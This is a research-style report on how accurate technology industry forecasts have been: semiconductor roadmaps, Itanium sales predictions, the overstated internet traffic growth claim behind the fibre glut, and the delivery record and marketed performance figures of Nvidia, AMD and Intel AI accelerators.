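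| Edition | Yearly growth in clock speed | Reason for the change | Total growth if the rate lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | about 41% | | 31 times |
| 2001 | 17% | Steps could not get much shorter | 4.8 times |
| 2007 | 8% | Limit of 130 watts per chip | 2.2 times |
| 2013 (as planned) | 4% | Leakage from faster transistors | 1.5 times |

Heat caused the cuts in both 2007 and 2013. The heat from a working transistor is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed per volt to switch it) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each has 0.7 of the capacitance, and they can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, its square is about half, so each transistor gives off half as much heat and the chip stays as cool as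 before. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out this rule in 1974, and it explains why chips could get faster for decades without overheating.

If the voltage stays the same, each transistor gives off as much heat as before, but each generation fits twice as many into the same area. After two generations, that area produces four times the heat. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak current even when they are supposed to be off. To work well at a low voltage, a transistor has to turn on at a low voltage, and the leakage rises very steeply as that turn-on voltage falls.

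All of this was expected. Dennard's group noted the leakage problem in 1974, and the 2001 ITRS discussed it. Kahng reproduces a projection from the 2001 edition in which the share of a chip's logic that could be switched on at once fell to between 2 and 6 percent by about 2012. Yet the same edition's clock-speed table had no limit on total power, and the ITRS did not add one until 2007.

Kahng explains at least part of the delay. By 2007 the group knew that the speeds of real products were flattening. It still forecast growth of 8 percent a year, because it feared that a forecast of zero would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chips needed. Growth of 8 percent would have exceeded the power limit, so the group also assumed that transistors would switch 5 percent less often each year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

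The roadmap both forecast what would happen and set targets for researchers and funders. A target slightly out of reach may be good for research, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast. The working groups also had their own interests. Kahng writes that his group put its own industry and research community "first and foremost", and that academics often cited the ITRS to justify their projects. The roadmap's numbers were too high even though no vendor hype was involved.

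Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip, an approach that accelerators take much further. Kahng found in 2013 that the transistor counts in the 2009 model were still accurate. The model had assumed that server chips would stay at 260 square millimetres, but they had grown to about 530.

### Itanium

The roadmaps dealt with what the industry could make. Itanium shows what can happen when forecasters predict demand for a new design.

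In 1994, Intel and Hewlett-Packard announced that they would develop a new processor for large computers. Intel, which dominated personal computers, hoped to bring that business's low costs to a market where IBM and Sun Microsystems sold expensive machines. The new chip would handle data in 64-bit rather than 32-bit units. The companies designed it from scratch, so programmers would have to rewrite their software to use it properly.

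*Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy* (Markoff and Lohr, 2002), a *New York Times* article, reports that the companies planned to release Itanium in late 1997 but didn't release it until 2001, after spending an estimated $5 billion. The first version was slower than Intel's 32-bit Pentium chips. Google, which already ran 15,000 processors, turned down the improved Itanium 2 because it used 130 watts, and Google cared more about electricity consumption than speed. Meanwhile, AMD was preparing Opteron, a 64-bit chip that could run existing software almost unchanged.

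In 2000 the market research firm IDC predicted that customers would spend $28 billion on Itanium servers in 2004. Computable's *Verkoop Itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005), a Dutch trade report, put the actual figure at $1.5 billion, from 33,623 machines. IDC later gave it as $1.4 billion.

IDC repeatedly cut its forecasts of Itanium sales, but they remained high. The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* reported in January 2004 that IDC had lowered its forecast for 2007 from $8.7 billion to $7.5 billion. By February 2006 IDC was forecasting $6.6 billion for 2009, which implied growth of about 36 percent a year. At that rate, sales would reach about $3.5 billion in 2007, less than half the earlier $7.5 billion forecast.

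### How Intel's plans became an analyst's numbers

Itanium had no past sales when IDC made its 2000 forecast, so IDC must have relied largely on what Intel, Hewlett-Packard and other companies said they would build, plus a guess about how customers would respond. MicroDesign Resources also published a forecast that year, *Intel's Itanium and IA-64, Technology and Market Forecast*.

Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP all backed Itanium at some point, and Hewlett-Packard planned to replace two of its own processor lines with it. This support would have looked impressive, but these companies were mostly relying on the same promise from Intel. Intel and Hewlett-Packard were clearly sincere, given what they spent, but they were wrong about what customers wanted.

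Pollock and Williams call firms such as Gartner, IDC's largest competitor, "promissory organisations". These firms produce claims about the future of technology as a business, and they also judge vendors' claims. Pollock and Williams's book *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* describes a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms.

Buyers pay attention to industry analysts. Pollock and Williams followed an English local council that was choosing a software supplier and had a favourite. The council asked Gartner about the company, but Gartner's analysts had never heard of it, and one advised against the purchase. The supplier protested that Gartner had no category for its kind of product. A second analyst then met the supplier's staff and was impressed, but the council still dropped the supplier.

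An analyst firm does not necessarily suffer much for being wrong. At a conference, Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 customers. One was that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 percent of campuses by 2001, and few people in the room thought it had happened. The audience laughed, the analyst pointed out the parts that had more or less come true, and nobody seemed to mind. Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose", and contrast them with the firm's ratings of vendors, which it researches carefully and defends because they decide who wins business. A market forecast four years ahead is probably closer to the conference prediction, and IDC's customers evidently kept buying its forecasts after 2004.

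Vendors then quote the analysts' forecasts. In March 2003 an Intel spokesman told reporters that IDC expected 25,000 Itanium servers to ship that year. The Register's *IDC forecasts 2003 will be a good/bad year for Itanium* (2003) found that an IDC press release from the previous December had predicted a bad year for the chip. Actual shipments that year were 18,730. When a vendor's plans shape an analyst's forecast and the vendor then cites it, a reader may mistake the forecast for independent confirmation of the vendor's view.

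IDC's *Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium* (Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues, 2006) shows in more detail how vendors' promises entered the firm's reasoning. It opened with a pledge by the chip's backers to spend $10 billion on software support and marketing by 2010, and described this as the start of the "next phase of growth". The $6.6 billion forecast was made a few months before the pledge. IDC also surveyed 501 American technology buyers, about 24 percent of whom had bought an Itanium server. More than a third of those who knew the chip said they were very likely to buy one within 18 months, though saying so did not commit them to buying. Hewlett-Packard's customers were the most interested, and Hewlett-Packard was phasing out the processor that many of them used. Among other companies' customers, only 13 percent had bought an Itanium server.

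Still, IDC departed from Intel's view of Itanium. It announced its January 2004 forecast cut on the same day that Intel's head of server processors told journalists Itanium would one day outsell Xeon, Intel's conventional server chip. IDC warned that compatible 64-bit chips like AMD's would take sales from Itanium. It identified the right problem but still forecast several times too much growth, perhaps because it was adjusting an earlier forecast that was far too high.

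### What separated the claims that held

The same forecasters predicted density and clock speed over the same 15-year horizon, with the same industry behind them. The main difference was that manufacturers found new ways to shrink transistors when the old ones stopped working, but nobody found a way to keep lowering the voltage without leakage. Joint planning can get researchers to work on a problem in time, but it can't guarantee a solution. The ITRS marked its unsolved problems in red. Accelerator vendors' roadmaps have no such marking, so an outsider cannot easily tell which promised products depend on problems that engineers have yet to solve.

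Sales forecasts were much less accurate over longer periods. The one-year forecast that Intel quoted in 2003 was a third too high, while IDC's four-year forecast was too high by a factor of 20. The forecasts also differed in how much customers would have to change. A company that bought a denser version of its old processor could keep using its old software, but Itanium's buyers had to rewrite theirs. In that respect, Itanium is a better precedent for a start-up with an unfamiliar chip than for Nvidia's next GPU, which will run most of the software written for the last one.

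These three cases are famous because they went unusually well or unusually badly, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary forecast fails.

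## How well did network, cloud and graphics suppliers read demand in earlier booms?

In *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), the U.S. Department of Commerce stated that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Telecommunications companies, investors and journalists repeated the figure for more than two years, and companies built networks to carry traffic growing at that rate. From 1997 onward, traffic actually only about doubled each year.

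### Where the 100-day claim came from

The Commerce Department printed the claim twice, first as fact and then as an estimate by UUNET. UUNET, owned by the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. The endnotes for both passages lead to the same 1997 paper by Inktomi. Inktomi sold software that saved network capacity by storing copies of popular web pages close to users, so it stood to gain from a shortage of capacity.

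Dreazen reports in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, that Inktomi got the figure from Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. He also found that WorldCom was the only source behind similar statements by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies. Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, reports that an industry association traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release, and that Inktomi's data ended in 1996.

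The claim looked better supported each time it was repeated. When a Commerce Department report included the supplier's estimate of its own market, the Associated Press wrote that "the government said" traffic was doubling every 100 days.

### Checking the claim

Anyone could have checked the claim about internet traffic growth with simple arithmetic, because the starting point was public. The US National Science Foundation funded the internet backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic at about 15 terabytes a month. In *Internet growth*, written around 2001, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, calculated what would have followed if traffic had doubled every three months, the most commonly quoted version of the claim.

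If traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown 16-fold each year and almost 17-million-fold over six years. The backbones would have been carrying about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Even with a generous count of 500 million users, each would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second, typically went online for less than an hour a day, and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected.

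Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated actual traffic from the little data that network operators released. They found that it had grown about 100 percent a year since early 1997, whereas doubling every three or four months would mean growth of 700 to 1,500 percent a year. The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when the web reached the general public and traffic grew roughly 100-fold over the two years. The table compares the estimates in Odlyzko's 2001 talk *Internet growth myths* with the traffic that doubling every 100 days would have produced from the end of 1996.

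| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The estimates after 1994 are extrapolated from limited evidence, but even if they are off by a factor of ten, the claim would still be at least 100 times too high by 2000.

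Odlyzko told a mailing list of network operators in 2010 that UUNET's O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had usually been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only the capacity of UUNET's own network. In a 1998 talk, Sidgmore said fairly explicitly that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked him about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither man noticed.

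Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. UUNET measured its capacity by multiplying the length of its lines by their speed. Coluccio (2010) objected on the same mailing list that this measure leaves out traffic. O'Dell's slides from May 2000 showed UUNET's US capacity growing about sevenfold a year between mid-1997 and mid-1999. Late in 2000 he wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

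Confusion between capacity and usage does not explain everything UUNET's executives said. In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, the chief operating officer, told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, and "usage" can hardly mean capacity. WorldCom officials conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely if ever grown that fast, but denied that the company had deliberately misled anyone.

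### Why insiders did not correct it

In 2010 Odlyzko asked people who had worked in the industry what they had believed at the time, and Young (2010) reproduces his summary of the replies. Those who joined in the late 1990s, often at small companies with rapidly growing traffic, tended to take the claim seriously. Veterans at large networks were sure by then that it was false, because they could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with them and heard from equipment suppliers what UUNET was buying.

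They had several reasons to say nothing in public. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that customers would think it was losing market share if it reported slower growth than its competitors. Some engineers did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside companies, because people examined expansion plans less closely when they believed the internet was growing explosively.

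Odlyzko worked at AT&T, whose internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. In late 2000, some customers asked why AT&T's researchers said it only doubled. Odlyzko persuaded the division's managers and engineers that the researchers were right. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising quickly. Yet many of the managers and engineers seemed disappointed, because the belief that AT&T was losing ground had helped them get money from the company.

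Outsiders had little data to check the claim against, because operators kept their traffic figures secret once public measurement ended. In March 2000, the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. The exchange's website showed that doubling took about twice as long.

### The overbuild

The claim gave companies a reason to lay as much fibre-optic cable as they could pay for. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand in the next few years. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3's stock in 1998 by comparing bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is.

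Evidence from Switzerland counted against the attic theory. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic rose briefly, then went back to growing at about 88 percent a year, as it did after later expansions.

In a December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko compared supply with demand over the four years to the end of 2001. Companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre raised what each could carry about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

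The fourfold figure is based on how long-distance bandwidth was used at the end of 1997. The internet took up only 10 percent. Telephone calls took up 45 percent and were growing 10 percent a year, and companies' private data lines took up the other 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year. With the internet doubling annually, four years of growth gives 0.10 × 16 + 0.45 × 3.8 + 0.45 × 1.5, or about 4. If internet traffic had really grown 12.5-fold a year, as claimed, the same sum would come to about 2,500, and the builders' plans would have made sense, since even 500 times the capacity would have been too little.

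By 2002 American companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fibre they had installed, according to figures Dreazen cites from the research firm TeleGeography. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the two previous years, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. The 2.7 percent figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre in it, so a sensible company lays plenty of spare strands. An analyst at the consulting firm RHK estimated that traffic filled 5 to 15 percent of capacity on links with working equipment attached.

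Suppliers remained optimistic after the crash. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reported that manufacturers and their trade association were predicting a shortage soon. eWeek described a study that the consulting firm TeleChoice did with the cooperation of major carriers. The study called the glut largely a myth and found 63 percent of routes between major cities at or near capacity. It counted equipped links on 22 busy routes. Companies could relieve a shortage on those links by attaching equipment to spare fibre, so such a shortage was compatible with a huge surplus of fibre in the ground.

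Accounts differ on how much of the overbuilding the claim caused. Sidak (2003), a lawyer and economist, argued that WorldCom's false traffic reports and accounting fraud encouraged companies to overinvest. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) puts more weight on changes in technology and regulation, which opened the market and made its future very hard to forecast. Money was also easy to raise, and more than a dozen companies chose to build similar networks. The case of Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, suggests that a company could fail without believing the claim. Its business plan assumed that demand would double each year, which was about right, but rivals with wilder expectations built competing cables and it went bankrupt.

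### Cisco's orders

Cisco sold the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, so it saw network operators' orders before almost anyone else. Fraser reports that John Chambers, its chief executive, recalled that the company was growing by over 70 percent a year in December 2000. The same month, Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), and some smaller carriers went bankrupt.

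In April 2001 Cisco forecast that revenue for the current quarter would fall about 30 percent from the previous quarter's $6.7 billion, and that it would write off about $2.5 billion of inventory (Cisco, 2001). Larry Carter, the finance chief, said that demand had exceeded Cisco's expectations through most of 2000 and that the company had kept adding stock and capacity to meet it. The magazine CFO puts the eventual write-off at $2.25 billion and also lists large write-downs at Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase.

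Cisco's spending shows that its managers believed their forecast, and they continued to believe most of it. In the April announcement, Cisco kept its long-term forecast of 30 to 50 percent yearly growth for its part of the industry. Cisco's revenue did not pass its fiscal 2001 level until fiscal 2005.

### The cloud, where the informed company kept quiet

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. For years it reported the income in a category called "Other", along with income from sources such as advertising. In April 2015 it published separate results for the first time, showing $1.57 billion of revenue and $265 million of operating profit in one quarter. Amazon's share price rose about 14 percent the next day, which suggests investors had not known how profitable the business was.

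Established suppliers had told the public to expect much less. In September 2008 Larry Ellison, then head of the database company Oracle, mocked cloud computing as a fashionable name for things the industry already did, though he said Oracle would use the term in its advertising. In 2013 Carl Eschenbach, president of VMware, which sold software for companies' own data centres, told business partners he found it hard to believe they could not beat Amazon, which he described as a company that sold books. In 2016 VMware agreed to offer its software on Amazon's cloud.

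Ellison and Eschenbach knew their own customers well. But many of Amazon's early cloud customers were start-ups that had never bought much from Oracle or VMware, so their choice of Amazon would not have shown up as lost orders. Amazon had no reason to publish its cloud profits, which would have attracted competitors. Jeff Bezos, its founder, later said the business went about seven years without serious competition.

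A forecaster who collected vendors' public statements in 2010 would therefore have underestimated the cloud. Vendors talk a lot about a market when they want to attract investors or partners to it, but may not mention one they want to keep to themselves.

### Fifty billion devices

Cisco also made a forecast specific enough to check. In April 2011 Dave Evans, who worked in the company's consulting group, counted 12.5 billion devices connected to the internet in 2010 and predicted 25 billion by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, had already forecast the same 50 billion. More devices would need more network equipment, so both companies stood to gain if customers believed them.

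Cisco's 2011 forecast of connected devices in 2020 was more than double the number its own later figures imply. In 2020 it reported 18.4 billion devices for 2018 and forecast 29.3 billion for 2023. Steady growth between those points gives about 22 billion for 2020, and the research firm IoT Analytics arrived at a similar number. By 2015, Ericsson had cut its own forecast for 2020 to 26 billion.

### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

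Some cryptocurrencies pay new coins to whoever first solves a numerical puzzle, and people who run computers to do this are called miners. GPUs were well suited to the puzzles used by Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies. When its price rose sharply in 2017, miners bought GeForce cards, which Nvidia designed and marketed for video games.

Nvidia also introduced products specifically for miners that year and reported their sales outside its gaming business, but it still counted the GeForce cards that miners bought as gaming. Gaming revenue grew 52 percent year over year in the quarter that ended in July 2017 and 25 percent in the following quarter.

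Nvidia could not see directly who used its GeForce cards, because it sold mostly to card makers and distributors. But in May 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that cryptocurrency miners were raising demand for gaming chips. Nvidia left this out of two quarterly reports. It did mention miners' effect on other parts of its business, and the SEC found that this implied miners had not significantly affected gaming. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

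Cryptocurrency prices fell during 2018, and unsold graphics cards piled up at distributors and shops. In November 2018 Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.70 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter ending in January 2019. Analysts had expected about $3.4 billion. Actual revenue was $2.21 billion, 18 percent below Nvidia's forecast, and gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion to $954 million in one quarter. In his letter to shareholders, Huang blamed weak demand in China as well as the leftover stock, so the drop in demand from cryptocurrency miners does not explain the whole fall.

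Much the same thing happened in 2022, when Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.10 billion for the quarter ending in July but brought in $6.70 billion, mainly because gaming sales fell sharply. Adding a few percent to Nvidia's guidance would have made both forecasts less accurate.

Investors sued in December 2018, alleging that Nvidia and Huang had misled them about how much of the growth in gaming came from miners. They cited an estimate by RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, that miners had bought $1.35 billion more of Nvidia's products than the company had disclosed. A district court dismissed the suit, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Nvidia's appeal in 2024, then dropped it without a ruling.

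*Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in November 2026 to settle claims that it misled investors. People who bought the stock in 2017 and 2018 could share the money, according to Richards (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to pay $290M to resolve claims it misled investors*. A federal judge in California still has to approve the deal, and the first hearing is on 4 February 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit*, adds that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and expects its insurers to pay most of the sum. If the judge approves the settlement, no court will decide what Nvidia's managers knew.

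### What a seller can learn from its orders

Cisco's 70 percent growth and Nvidia's GeForce sales were real, but the final user is harder to see when goods pass through several hands. Cisco sold equipment to carriers, which served internet start-ups that were spending their investors' money. Nvidia's staff picked up signs of who the final users were, but the company did not pass this information on to investors. Cloud companies rent out many of the accelerators they buy, so a vendor may know how many chips a cloud company has ordered without knowing what they will be used for.

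Orders are also a poor guide to how long demand will last, because they depend on both how fast usage grows and how much spare capacity customers want. Suppose carriers keep twice as much capacity as traffic, and traffic doubles in a year from 200 units to 400. They have to order 400 units to raise capacity from 400 to 800. The next year, traffic grows 85 percent, to 740. If carriers still want capacity of twice their traffic, they need 1,480 units and order 680, 70 percent more than the year before. If money is tight and they settle for one and a half times their traffic, they need only 1,110 and order 310, 22 percent less than the year before.

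Something similar happened in telecommunications, though carriers had far more spare capacity to use up. The collapse hit equipment suppliers even though US internet traffic grew 85 percent in 2002 and the industry's total revenue from services was still rising, as Odlyzko showed in another talk on the crash.

Vendors can also face competition from their own used equipment. In 2001 failed start-ups were selling barely used Cisco equipment on eBay, and in 2018 cryptocurrency miners were selling their graphics cards. The more a vendor sells to customers who may not last, the more used equipment will be on the market if they fail.

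## Have AI accelerators arrived on time and performed as advertised?

Since October 2023, when Nvidia resumed publishing roadmaps, it has delivered a new or upgraded GPU in every year for which it promised one, but its more ambitious plans have fared worse. Most of the speed gains it advertises are real under the conditions it chose, but customers who use the chips differently get much smaller gains.

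### The delivery record

| Product | Announced | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | October 2023 | 2024 | Shipped in 2024 |
| Nvidia B100 | October 2023 | 2024 | Analysts judged in August 2024 that Nvidia had cancelled it |
| Nvidia "X100" | October 2023 | 2025 | Nvidia upgraded Blackwell instead; its next new design came in 2026 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and its 72-GPU cabinet) | March 2024 | Second half of 2024 | First cabinet ran in October 2024; large volumes came about a quarter late |
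| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | June 2024 | 2025 | Arrived in 2025 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | June 2024 | 2026, later the second half of 2026 | Began shipping in August 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra in the Kyber cabinet | March 2025 | Second half of 2027 | SemiAnalysis reported a slip to 2028; Nvidia said its roadmap was intact |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Absent from the March 2026 roadmap |
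| AMD MI325X | June 2024 | Late 2024 | Chips shipped on time; complete servers followed in early 2025 |
| AMD MI350 series | June 2024 | 2025 | Launched in June 2025 |
| AMD MI400 series | June 2024 | 2026 | AMD was publishing performance figures by July 2026 |
| Intel Falcon Shores | February 2022 | 2024, later 2025 | Intel dropped it as a product in January 2025 |
| Intel Rialto Bridge | May 2022 | 2023 | Intel cancelled it in March 2023 |

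Nvidia moved to yearly releases with its October 2023 roadmap. In *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition*, Patel and Xie (2023) argued that the company had brought forward two chips, the B100 and one labelled "X100", because Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Intel were threatening its position. Neither chip went to plan. Wu and colleagues had found that delays are longer when a company announces a product in response to a competitor, and both chips fit that pattern, although "X" may only have been a placeholder for a name Nvidia had yet to choose.

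In August 2024 analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, wrote that Nvidia had to redo part of the Blackwell chip and would be about three months late. They also thought Nvidia had "effectively canceled" the B100 in favour of the faster B200, according to Saleem's *KeyBanc Believes That NVIDIA Has “Effectively Canceled” The B100 Chip*. They expected little harm to Nvidia's results, because customers were ordering more Hopper chips in the meantime. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that production was "on track to ramp" in the second half of the year. Later that month, Kress told investors that Nvidia had changed Blackwell's mask, the template for printing the chip, to get more working chips from each wafer. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The spokesperson's statement was only just accurate, and it did not reveal the redesign.

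Forecasts of AI models should also allow for the time between a chip's arrival and the release of the first model trained on it. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, points out that Microsoft had its first Blackwell cabinet running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on such cabinets, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, trained entirely on them, in February 2026. These releases came 14 and 16 months after Microsoft's first cabinet was running.

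Vera Rubin is Nvidia's clearest success. In August 2026 the company expected to sell $20 billion of it in the quarter ending in October, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it did. The chip's memory is also faster than planned. In March 2025 Nvidia said it would move 13 terabytes a second. The current figure is about 22, judging by *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical guide that puts the chip's memory bandwidth at 2.74 times Blackwell Ultra's.

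Shipment volume is harder to judge because the roadmap gave a half-year but no quantity. In November 2026 the bank Nomura cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin deliveries by 19 percent, to 1.63 million units, citing production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026).

### Kyber

Kyber is the cabinet that Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra. It would link 144 GPU packages, up from 72 in the current cabinet. A package is the unit that plugs into a server, and it holds one or more dies, or pieces of silicon. Wiring the packages together would take more than 20,000 cables, so Nvidia planned to use a single circuit board instead. Trade analysts describe the board as 78 layers thick and close to a square metre. Huang held it up on stage in March 2026.

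In July SemiAnalysis reported that problems manufacturing this board had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) adds that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap made of two current cabinets bolted back to back, because its largest customers balked at it. Nvidia had also cut Rubin Ultra from four dies to two.

Nvidia replied only, "Our roadmap is intact." It did not answer Tom's Hardware's request for details, so outsiders could not tell whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. Later that month, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin without addressing the reported delay, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. In November, Kress said in Nvidia's results announcement that "our roadmap is on track".

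These statements and the SemiAnalysis report could all be true. Lockwood's notes from March 2026 show that Nvidia was by then offering Rubin Ultra in the current cabinet as well as in Kyber. If Nvidia sells Rubin Ultra in the current cabinet in 2027, it can say it kept its date.

A forecaster who relied on the March 2025 roadmap would still be badly wrong. In it, Nvidia promised a Rubin Ultra cabinet with 144 packages of 100 petaflops each in FP4 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second), or about 14,400 petaflops in total. If Rubin Ultra ships with 72 packages per cabinet and two dies per package, each die as fast as planned, the total will be 3,600 petaflops. That is a quarter of what Nvidia promised and no more than it planned for the ordinary Rubin cabinet of 2026, though Rubin Ultra might still have better memory.

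### AMD, Intel and what the late products share

AMD has kept its public dates about as well as Nvidia has. Patel and Xie heard that AMD had cancelled an early MI350X before announcing it, partly because on paper the chip could not compete with Nvidia's B100. If they and KeyBanc were both right, AMD dropped the chip partly because of a competitor that Nvidia hardly sold. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared each vendor's best GPU year by year and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead, though not by enough to shift the market.

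Intel's record is much worse. It never sold two of the chips in its 2022 plans. Lockwood could think of only two vendors, Nvidia and Intel, that had cancelled accelerators after announcing them publicly.

Nvidia's dates seem to have been safest when customers had little to change. Rubin went into the same type of cabinet as Blackwell, and Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, explain that it can run Blackwell's most heavily tuned code. The move from Hopper to Blackwell required a new cabinet and a rewrite of that code, and Blackwell was late. Kyber is another new cabinet. Feynman, which Nvidia has scheduled for 2028, will need another rewrite, so its date looks riskier than Rubin's did. (Four or five products are not many to build a rule on.)

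### What goes into an advertised multiplier

In March 2025 NVIDIA showed a chart on which Hopper scored 1, Blackwell 68 and Rubin 900. These scores almost exactly match the ratios between the published specifications. A server with eight Hopper GPUs reaches 16 petaflops in FP8. A cabinet of 72 Blackwell Ultra packages reaches 1,080 in FP4, or 67.5 times as much, and the planned Kyber cabinet would reach 14,400, or 900 times as much.

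| Source of the gain over Hopper | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| More packages in the machine (72 or 144 instead of 8) | 9 | 18 |
| More dies in each package | 2 | 4 |
| FP4 instead of FP8 | 3 | 3 |
| Faster dies, compared in FP8 | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| All four multiplied | 67.5 | about 900 |

The first row describes a larger machine, which also costs more. Linking more packages has some value, since the largest models do not fit on eight GPUs, but a buyer could always have bought nine Hopper servers. Nvidia accounted for the higher cost in a second chart, which put cost per unit of performance at 1 for Hopper, 0.13 for Blackwell and 0.03 for Rubin. By its own estimate, a dollar bought about 8 times as much performance with Blackwell as with Hopper, and would buy about 33 times as much with Rubin.

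**Number format.** Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, but Blackwell Ultra is about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8 because Nvidia reassigned some of the high-precision circuitry to FP4. Nvidia's comparison here of Hopper in FP8 with Blackwell in FP4 is fair only if the model gives equally good answers in both formats.

**Sparse and dense figures.** Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero. If at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, the chip does the same job in half the time. On this basis, Nvidia put the speed of the H100, its main Hopper chip, at 1,979 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in FP16. The dense figure, which assumes no zeros, is 989. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, call quoting the sparse figure a rule of "Jensen math" and write that no one uses the sparse mode. Another of their rules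 is that Nvidia adds together the speeds of the links between chips in both directions, while the networking industry normally quotes one direction. Nvidia did mark the chart of 68 and 900 "without sparsity".

The newest rule Patel and colleagues described was that Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, so for a year the Vera Rubin NVL72 was called the "NVL144". Nvidia then went back to counting packages, and "NVL144" came to mean Kyber, which is planned to be four times as fast as the Vera Rubin system that first had the name.

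Sales figures changed units too. In March 2025 Nvidia compared 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the four largest US cloud companies in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs so far in 2025. That is a 2.8-fold increase, but Nvidia counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, as it disclosed on the slide. The number of packages rose only 1.4 times, to 1.8 million. Counting dies is arguably the better guide to computing power, since a Blackwell die is only slightly faster than a Hopper die in the same format, but switching between packages and dies makes sales figures misleading to compare.

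Even specialists can misread Nvidia's designs. Lockwood compared the Kyber models displayed in 2025 and 2026, counted half as many compute trays in the newer one, and concluded that Nvidia had halved the cabinet. He guessed that its power draw had fallen from 600 kilowatts to about 300. But he assumed four packages per tray in both years, while Patel and colleagues had counted two per tray in the 2025 design. With two per tray in 2025 and four in 2026, both designs have 144 packages. This agrees with the speed Nvidia published, so the 600-kilowatt figure may still be about right.

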